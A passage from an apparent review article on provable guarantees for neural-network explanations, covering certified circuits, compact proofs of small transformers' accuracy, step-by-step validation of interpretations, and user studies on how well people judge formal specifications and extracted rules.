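| TaxiNet | 5.8 filters, 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8 filters, 180 s |

All the certified circuits were faithful across the region. The method guarantees this because it starts with the whole network and deletes a component only after proving that the circuit stays faithful without it. The experiment's main finding is that the guarantee requires few extra components, between 2% and 26%, though it takes thousands of times longer to obtain.

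The sampled circuits probably did so badly partly because the algorithm keeps deleting as long as the sampled scores stay within the tolerance. A circuit can therefore come close to the tolerance at the sampled points and exceed it nearby. A stricter tolerance during the search might help, but it would not give a guarantee.

Circuits found with zero or average patching passed the patching-robustness check in 33% to 63% of cases. The certified circuits for MNIST were smaller, with 17 neurons instead of 19 or 20. Hadad and colleagues also used the hitting-set method from the section on provable explanations to compute a lower bound on circuit size. Some circuits matched that bound, so no smaller circuit could meet the same guarantee.

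None of these proofs explains what the components compute. An engineer with a certified list of 16 neurons knows where to look, but someone still has to interpret the neurons.

### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

A circuit also depends on the examples used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a statistical guarantee that needs no verifier. Its program runs an existing circuit-finding method on 1,000 random subsets of a dataset, leaving out each example with probability p. It keeps a component if, with 99.9% confidence, the component appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits.

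If someone adds, removes or replaces r examples, a random subset contains none of the affected examples with probability p^r, in which case the change makes no difference. The component's share can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^r, and the component keeps a majority as long as τ − (1 − p^r) is at least 0.5. The image experiments mainly used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which allows only one change. With larger datasets, the method can allow up to 59 changes.

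The argument guarantees only that a majority remains a majority. After one replacement, a component's share could drop from just over 95% to just over 55%. The program would then leave the component out of the circuit, contrary to the paper's theorem that the decision stays the same.

The method works on much larger models than Hadad and colleagues could handle, including the photograph classifier ResNet-101 and the early language model GPT-2 Small. On three GPT-2 tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right name, its circuits kept perfect accuracy with 38% to 75% fewer connections than circuits found by the usual method.

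But a stable circuit may not be faithful to the network. On a set of especially difficult photographs, ResNet-101 was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, and a circuit that is right where the network is wrong can't explain the network's mistake. Anani and colleagues also test each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. The 94% therefore doesn't establish their claim that the circuits generalise better.

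### Proving the accuracy of a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a whole network to prove how often the network is right. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

There are only 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models, but each extra number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64. The aim was to find out how much shorter a proof could be if it used knowledge of the weights.

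Each model has 8,320 weights and a single *attention head*. The head gives each number in the list a share of attention, with the shares adding up to 1, and uses these shares to combine the numbers' contributions to the output scores. The team found three regularities in the weights:

- Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4 on average, almost regardless of which number comes last.
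- Each number mostly raises its own output score, except for the smallest few.
- The order of the numbers matters very little, and so does a direct connection from the last number to the output.

In the list 62, 62, 62, 63, at the average rate, 63 gets 3.4 times as much attention as each 62, or 53% of the total. The model therefore favours 63 even in this difficult case. If the other numbers are much smaller, the largest gets nearly all the attention.

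To turn this explanation into a proof, the team wrote programs that calculate a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights. This bound provably never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. If the explanation fits a model badly, the bound will be weak but still valid.

### Shorter proofs, weaker bounds

The first shortcut checks only lists with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them could alone. If the model is right on all the simplified versions of a list, it is therefore right on the list itself. The team calls this the cubic proof because the number of combinations to check grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is 64 here.

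Sub-cubic proofs reduce computation further by grouping all numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst case for the group. They also replace some calculations with bounds that are faster to compute.

| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
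| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplified attention and direct connection | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Further simplified attention and direct connection | 2 million | 28.3% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every input and loses less than five percentage points. The last two strategies should scale better in theory, but on these models they prove less than the sub-cubic proof with about the same amount of computation.

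The averaging step avoids combining worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose a total is f + g, where f = y, g = −y, and y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0, but adding the separate minimums gives 0 + (−10) = −10. The program avoids this error by moving the part of g that depends only on y into f before taking the minimums. In the table, this doubles the bound without extra computation.

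Short proofs save more computation as the list gets longer. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, the cubic proof guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average and takes less than two minutes. Checking every input would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3.

### How small errors add up

The main obstacle is what the explanation leaves out. The matrix that determines attention consists almost entirely of one pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, and this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. Using only that pattern and bounding the small remainder works reasonably well.

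But calculating the full matrix takes a lot of computation, because it is a product of four smaller matrices. The team tried to simplify each of the four separately. Each simplification left only a small error, but the team didn't know how the errors interact, so they had to assume the worst case, in which the errors reinforce each other. The resulting bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude too large, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

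For example, if we add 32 errors of 0.1 with random signs, most of them cancel and the total is typically about 0.57. In the worst case, the total is 3.2, nearly six times as large. Multiplying four matrices involves three such sums in a row, so the gap can grow to a factor of about 180. Deeper networks have many more of these sums.

Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights, because they had already worked out how the models operate. The bounds did help to assess how good that understanding was. For proofs of the same type, the bounds were tighter on models whose attention came closer to the single pattern.

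### Comparing rival explanations

Proofs were more informative in a case where researchers disagreed. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that take two rearrangements of five objects and return the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 input pairs. One earlier team had explained such networks using matrices that represent the rearrangements, and another had used sets of rearrangements that a neuron treats alike.

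According to the new explanation, which combines the two, a typical network represents the objects as five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. A rearrangement shuffles the points, and the network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. The proof has three steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Its symmetry makes the right answer's lead over the other answers the same for every input pair, so one run is enough to find it.
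2. Bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones for each pair.
3. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

The team applied this to 100 trained networks, all of which were almost perfectly accurate when run on every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, but almost no accuracy for about half. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input. When the team turned the explanation based on groups of rearrangements into a proof, the lower bound on accuracy was 0% for all 100 networks.

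The failures led the team to re-examine the networks, and they found that 45 departed from their explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, and in others a direction that should have been the same for all pairs varied. The other 55 networks had an average bound of 91.7%, which accounts for the entire 50.4% average across all 100, so the proof established almost nothing for the 45. About ten others seemed to fit the explanation but still fell short of 95%, for unknown reasons.

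These proofs showed the team that their explanation covered only about half of the networks. Standard experiments might have missed this. An earlier team had supported its explanation by altering parts of a network and observing the effect. When Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network that the explanation could not fit, the results again favoured the explanation.

However, a bound of 0% is weaker evidence than a high bound, because someone has to translate the informal explanation into a program, and a poor translation can give a good explanation a low bound. Wu and colleagues wrote the program for the rival explanation themselves, and they acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been too strict.

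### Testing each step of an interpretation

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose tests that check every step of an explanation, using samples instead of proofs. They write the explanation as a program with the same number of steps as the network. One function translates the network's internal values into the program's symbols, and another translates them back. There are four tests for each step:

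- Run both from the start up to this step. Do their intermediate results agree?
- Give the program the network's actual values just before this step. Does it get the same result for this step?
- Replace all the network's steps so far with the program's. Does the final answer stay the same?
- Replace only this step. Does the final answer stay the same?

The first and third tests can reveal errors that build up over several steps, which the other two would miss.

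The team tried this on a two-layer transformer that decides whether a 2-SAT puzzle has a solution. 2-SAT puzzles are like the 3SAT puzzles in the first section, but with two conditions per clause. Each puzzle had ten clauses and up to five variables. According to the explanation, the first layer reads the clauses and the second tests assignments of true and false, with 34 neurons responding to different combinations of successful assignments.

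The clause-reading step passed the first test on every sampled puzzle, so with 95% confidence it fails on less than 0.004% of them. The next step was harder to explain. Palumbo and colleagues described the 34 neurons with decision trees and with simpler lists of assignments. With 95% confidence, the trees predict the wrong neuron states on at most 18.2% of puzzles and the lists on at most 30.9%. But when the researchers replaced the network's steps with these descriptions, the limits on how often the answer changed were 1.28% for the trees and 0.29% for the lists. Testing only the final answers would therefore have favoured the lists, although they describe the neurons less accurately.

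The result can also depend on how strictly the values have to match. The team tested a published explanation of a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. They found no disagreement when they ignored internal differences that don't affect the answer, but the explanation failed on almost every input when they compared the values from one step, rounded to one decimal place.

### How far this is from current language models

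None of these methods proves how a language model of practical size behaves. The models that find the largest number in their input are tiny and lack the MLP layers that language models place between attention layers. The circuits of Hadad and colleagues come from small image networks. Anani and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2 Small, but it guarantees the stability of the circuit-finding process rather than the model's behaviour.

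The task is also much easier to specify for these small models. "Return the largest number" defines the right answer for every input, but nobody has such a definition for a good reply to a question. *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, 2026) also starts from formal specifications. It uses causal abstraction to investigate whether trained transformers implement algorithms that they could express in theory. This technique compares the effect of changing a step in an algorithm with the effect of changing the corresponding values in the network.

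Opinions differ on whether compact proofs will be useful for large models. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) rate them highly as a way to judge explanations because they reward both accuracy and simplicity, but acknowledge that nobody knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models. Jaburi also worked on the study of rearrangements. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on finding the largest number, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal but sees the work as a useful step towards alternatives.

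Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst. In the example with 32 errors, this would allow for a total error of about 0.57 instead of 3.2. The bounds would be much tighter, but they could be wrong for a network whose errors reinforce each other.

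## Experiments on whether people can use formal properties

Someone has to judge whether a mined property describes acceptable behaviour, and that person must understand the property. Many researchers assume that people can understand formal statements because their meaning is exact. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) looked for evidence of this in 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic specifications as interpretable. Three of the papers cited social science research to support their methods, and none tested the claim on anyone besides the authors.

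### Judging a robot's rules

The three researchers, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, ran such a test themselves. They used signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about how measured quantities behave over time. In this notation, G means that a condition holds at every moment of a stated period, and F means that it holds at least once. Suppose a robot wins a game by reaching a goal within 30 steps without ever coming within one square of an opponent. We could try to guarantee a win with this rule:

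F₀₋₃₀(robot at the goal) ∧ G₀₋₂₀(distance to opponent > 1)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The rule requires the robot to reach the goal within the first 30 steps and to stay more than one square from the opponent for the first 20. The rule looks sensible but does not guarantee a win, because the robot could come too close at step 22 and reach the goal at step 25. To reject the rule, a reviewer has to think of a case like that.

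The game in the experiment was capture the flag. A blue agent had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents that never moved. Sixty-two adults took part, some from the general public and some from formal-methods research groups. Each saw 30 of 60 prepared cases, consisting of a map and a specification, and chose one of three answers:

- every plan that meets the specification wins
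- no plan can meet the specification
- some plan meets the specification but loses

Some specifications appeared as raw formulas, others as indented English text or as decision trees. All were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

Participants got 45% of the cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the prepared specifications were valid, so always choosing the first answer would have been right about 50% of the time, more often than the average participant.

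Participants tended to prefer the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the only problem. The length and nesting of the formula made no significant difference to accuracy either.

Participants erred towards approval. They were usually right when a specification was valid, but more than half the time they also approved specifications that allowed the blue agent to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. In a safety review, wrongly approving a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the approved specification permits a failure.

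Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.28. The 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. With so few people, the test could have missed a moderate difference in confidence.

### Asking people to show their work

Participants might do better if they had to explore what a specification allows. In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this with 55 people, using a simpler game with the same rules as the example above. Each person judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

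Before answering, two groups had to draw routes that met the specification, either three winning routes to call it valid or one losing route to call it invalid. For one of these groups, a program checked each route against the specification and gave feedback. A control group answered without drawing routes.

| Group | Accuracy (± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13 | 20 minutes |
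| Routes, no feedback | 66% ± 16 | 36 minutes |
| Routes with feedback | 67% ± 16 | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from each other. With about 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real gain of ten points. The figures leave out eight people who appeared to have given up. The overall average of 65% does not show an improvement on the 45% reported in 2023, because the game was different and participants chose between two answers instead of three.

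The exercise may have encouraged some mistakes. An invalid specification can still allow many winning routes, so three examples don't prove that every allowed route wins. Among people shown an invalid specification, those who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that met it than those who rejected it. The people who approved it understood the specification well enough to follow it but did not find an allowed route that fails to win.

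One participant used a better strategy and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. A verifier searches for a counterexample in the same way. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show reviewers edge cases, such as routes that only just satisfy the specification.

### Reading formulas and writing them

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied a more basic skill, knowing what a formula means. They began the study after two of them heard a roboticist introduce linear temporal logic with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. This logic describes a sequence of steps with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The next table shows the share of wrong answers.

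| Task | Class of 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Many errors came from adding or leaving out "always". For example, the formula "if red is on, then red is on three steps later" applies only to the first step because it doesn't begin with "always", but several people, including researchers, read it as a rule for every step. People also often misread "x until y", which requires y to happen eventually. Half of the larger class, and nine of the eleven students who thought aloud, treated it at least once as if x could continue forever without y happening.

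A program writes the formulas for mined properties, so people avoid the harder of these tasks. However, reviewers may still misunderstand a property that has been correctly translated into English. In the 2023 experiment, people given English translations of the formulas still misjudged what followed from them. An older study that Siu and colleagues cite found a similar drop in accuracy among students trained in Z, another specification language. The students were right 89% of the time about symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations.

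Greenman and colleagues also asked people whether one particular sequence of steps satisfies a formula. People did much better at this than at judging every possible plan in capture the flag. But Siu's team reanalysed the answers and again found people less reliable when the correct answer was no. In one of the three groups, right answers did not significantly outnumber wrong ones in those cases.

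### Programmers who liked what they read

A study of ordinary software had a more favourable result. The SpecSyn tool uses a language model to write specifications for C programs and a verifier to check them. In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 17 graduate students to rate specifications for 14 functions without telling them where the specifications came from. All the students had at least three years of programming experience and training in the specification language. They rated from 1 to 5 how well each specification helped them understand the program and how well it captured the program's intended function.

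| Source of the specification | Helps understanding | Captures the function |
|---|---|---|
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 |
| Written by people | 3.99 | 3.95 |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 |
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 |

The first three did not differ significantly, so the students found the best generated specifications about as helpful as those written by people. But the students only gave opinions. They did not have to predict what a function would return or decide whether a specification permitted an error. The 2023 experiment gives reason for caution about such opinions, because its participants preferred a format that did not improve their accuracy, and its experts were confident even when wrong.

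AutoSpec's specifications usually passed the verifier, but they often left out most of what the program did. In one example, the specifications included little more than the fact that a loop counter stays between 0 and its limit. The students' low ratings suggest they noticed that a specification can be proved without being worth reading.

### Does formal mean interpretable?

Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse having a precise meaning with being interpretable to people. The usual argument that people can use formal specifications is that every symbol has a defined meaning and every formula has an English translation. The specifications in the experiment were at most a paragraph long, much shorter than those for a real system.

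A program could have checked every plan in the experiment, because winning the game has an exact definition. Hurley and colleagues say that winning stands in for goals that are hard to formalise, such as watching out for nearby cyclists. A person has to check plans against goals like these.

A better objection is that the participants had little practice. Even formal-methods experts rarely check specifications by hand, and both experiments lasted a single session. People trained to find loopholes, such as lawyers or auditors, might do better, but neither experiment tested them. The results therefore undermine the claim that formal specifications are inherently interpretable, but they don't show that people could never learn to use them.

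None of these four studies tested a property mined from a neural network. Such properties could be easier to judge, because most don't involve time, or harder, because they may contain dozens of numerical limits or neuron states that mean nothing to the reader. But the reviewer's task has the same form. If a rule gives one aircraft advisory for a range of positions and speeds, the reviewer has to decide whether the advisory is right for all of them. The bias towards approval is a reason to give limited weight to informal endorsements, such as the experts' confirmation of a few ACAS Xu rules.

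### Rule length, trees and explanations

Researchers often measure the size of a rule set instead of testing whether people can understand it. *NN2Rules* (2022), for example, extracts rules from neural networks and measures their comprehensibility by how many there are. Experiments only partly support this measure.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote sets of rules by hand to imitate those that machine learning produces. The rules recommended food or medicine for imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check whether a given one was correct, or decide whether changing one observation would affect its correctness.

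Each additional line of rules added about one second to the answer time, and each new concept defined in the rules added about six seconds. Length had no significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed. Participants took longer and made more errors on questions about a changed observation than on predictions. Abductive and contrastive explanations are supposed to help with this kind of question, so they address a real difficulty.

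People also took roughly 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules gave a concept its own name than when they spelled out its conditions in place. Inventing names for groups of conditions may therefore not make mined rules quicker to use, although familiar words such as "wheel" could work differently. The study provides little evidence about large rule sets, because its longest had ten lines and some mined sets contain thousands of rules. Its analysis also included only the 367 of 900 recruits who met its criteria, mainly by passing the practice questions.

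People don't necessarily find shorter rules more convincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) collected nearly 3,000 judgements of learned rules from 390 people. They found no preference for shorter rules, and in two of four subject areas people leaned towards longer ones. Plausibility is different from comprehension, which they define as making few mistakes when applying a model to new cases. A detailed rule that sounds convincing could even make an approval bias worse.

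The arrangement of the rules can also matter. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites an experiment in which people interpreted separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than if-then-else lists, where a rule applies only if all earlier ones fail. It also notes that no complete study of rule complexity and understanding existed at the time.

Bastani and colleagues tested whether 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning could use an extracted decision tree. The tree had 31 nodes and imitated a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees that vote. On one question, 91% answered correctly with the tree. People with this training can evidently follow a small surrogate, whether or not it closely matches the original model. For neural networks, *CORTEX* (2025) describes a questionnaire in which six groups of people worked with decision-tree and argument-based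 explanations of deep networks.

Evidence on explanations of single decisions is mixed. Anchors, the sampling method discussed earlier, gives if-then rules without a proof, while LIME scores how much each feature contributes to a decision. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes two studies that compared them. In one, people were more accurate and more confident with Anchors. In the other, which used tabular data, people were better at predicting what the model would do with LIME's explanations.

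No published experiment seems to have tested proved abductive explanations on people. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) groups pixels into bundles and calls the resulting explanations easier to understand, based on the researchers' own observations. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites psychological findings that people prefer short explanations. It concludes that a compact statement of what must change to alter a decision, where one exists, suits people better than a list of changes that would each be enough. By that argument, an abductive explanation with hundreds of pixels would suit people poorly.

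It would not be difficult to test directly whether proving an explanation helps people or only reassures them. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) had people classify items using explanations derived from a logic program, and studied how removing or grouping irrelevant details affected performance and mental effort. A similar experiment could give one group proved explanations and another group unproved ones of the same size, then ask both to predict the network's decisions on altered inputs.

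### What an auditor can do without understanding the model

An outside auditor can avoid some of these problems by having a verifier check the general claim. Given the network and the stated property, the auditor can repeat the proof with a different verifier, without knowing how anyone found the property. This also works for abductive explanations, because Bassan and colleagues write both sufficiency and minimality as ordinary verifier queries. Since verifiers have bugs and real hardware rounds numbers, the auditor should also test the deployed program.

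*Procedure without Judgment* (2026) tests small language models in a setting that suggests how human auditors could work when a company refuses to hand over its model. The language model has to find a minimal sufficient set of features for one decision without seeing the function that made it. It has 30 turns, and can request the decision for any input or use an exact checker to test whether a set of features is sufficient. A human auditor could make the same two kinds of query, but would still need evidence that the checker was examining the model in use, because the company could connect it to a different one.

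Proved properties are also useful for comparing versions of a network. After retraining, the auditor can check the old properties on the new network. If one fails, the verifier may return an input that violates it, and the developers can explain whether they intended the change. The comparison works best for properties stated in terms of the inputs, such as distances and angles. A rule about neuron 33 may be meaningless after retraining, because neuron 33 in the new network can respond to something else.

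Weak properties will miss many changes. SpecSyn detects weak specifications by altering a program so that it behaves differently, then counting how many altered versions violate the specification. This method might also work for networks. An auditor could make small changes to a network's weights and see which properties stop holding. A property that still holds after every change, including those that cause serious errors, offers little protection.

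Counterexamples make the auditor's job easier, because the auditor has to judge only one case, but understanding why the network fails on it may still be hard. *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the counterexamples from conventional verification tools as lengthy and cryptic. It proposes testing whether added explanations help Bosch engineers find the fault in an airbag specification, but reports no results. A counterexample for an image classifier is a single picture, but it may not suggest a cause if it differs from a normal picture by faint noise.

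The auditor must also decide which properties to check, because a developer could supply a hundred true statements and leave out the situations where the network fails. Siu and colleagues recommend showing reviewers several specifications and asking which is right, instead of asking them to approve one. They also suggest showing examples of the behaviour that a specification allows. For a rule that covers a box of inputs, a program could display the most dangerous corner, such as the closest intruder on a collision course. That would have drawn attention to the ACAS Xu rule whose printed limits give "clear of conflict" for an aircraft approaching head-on.

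Proof-based audits are also limited to networks that verifiers can handle. Refaeli and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that existing verifiers still do not scale to state-of-the-art networks. So far, auditors of the largest models can only test a proposed property rather than prove it.
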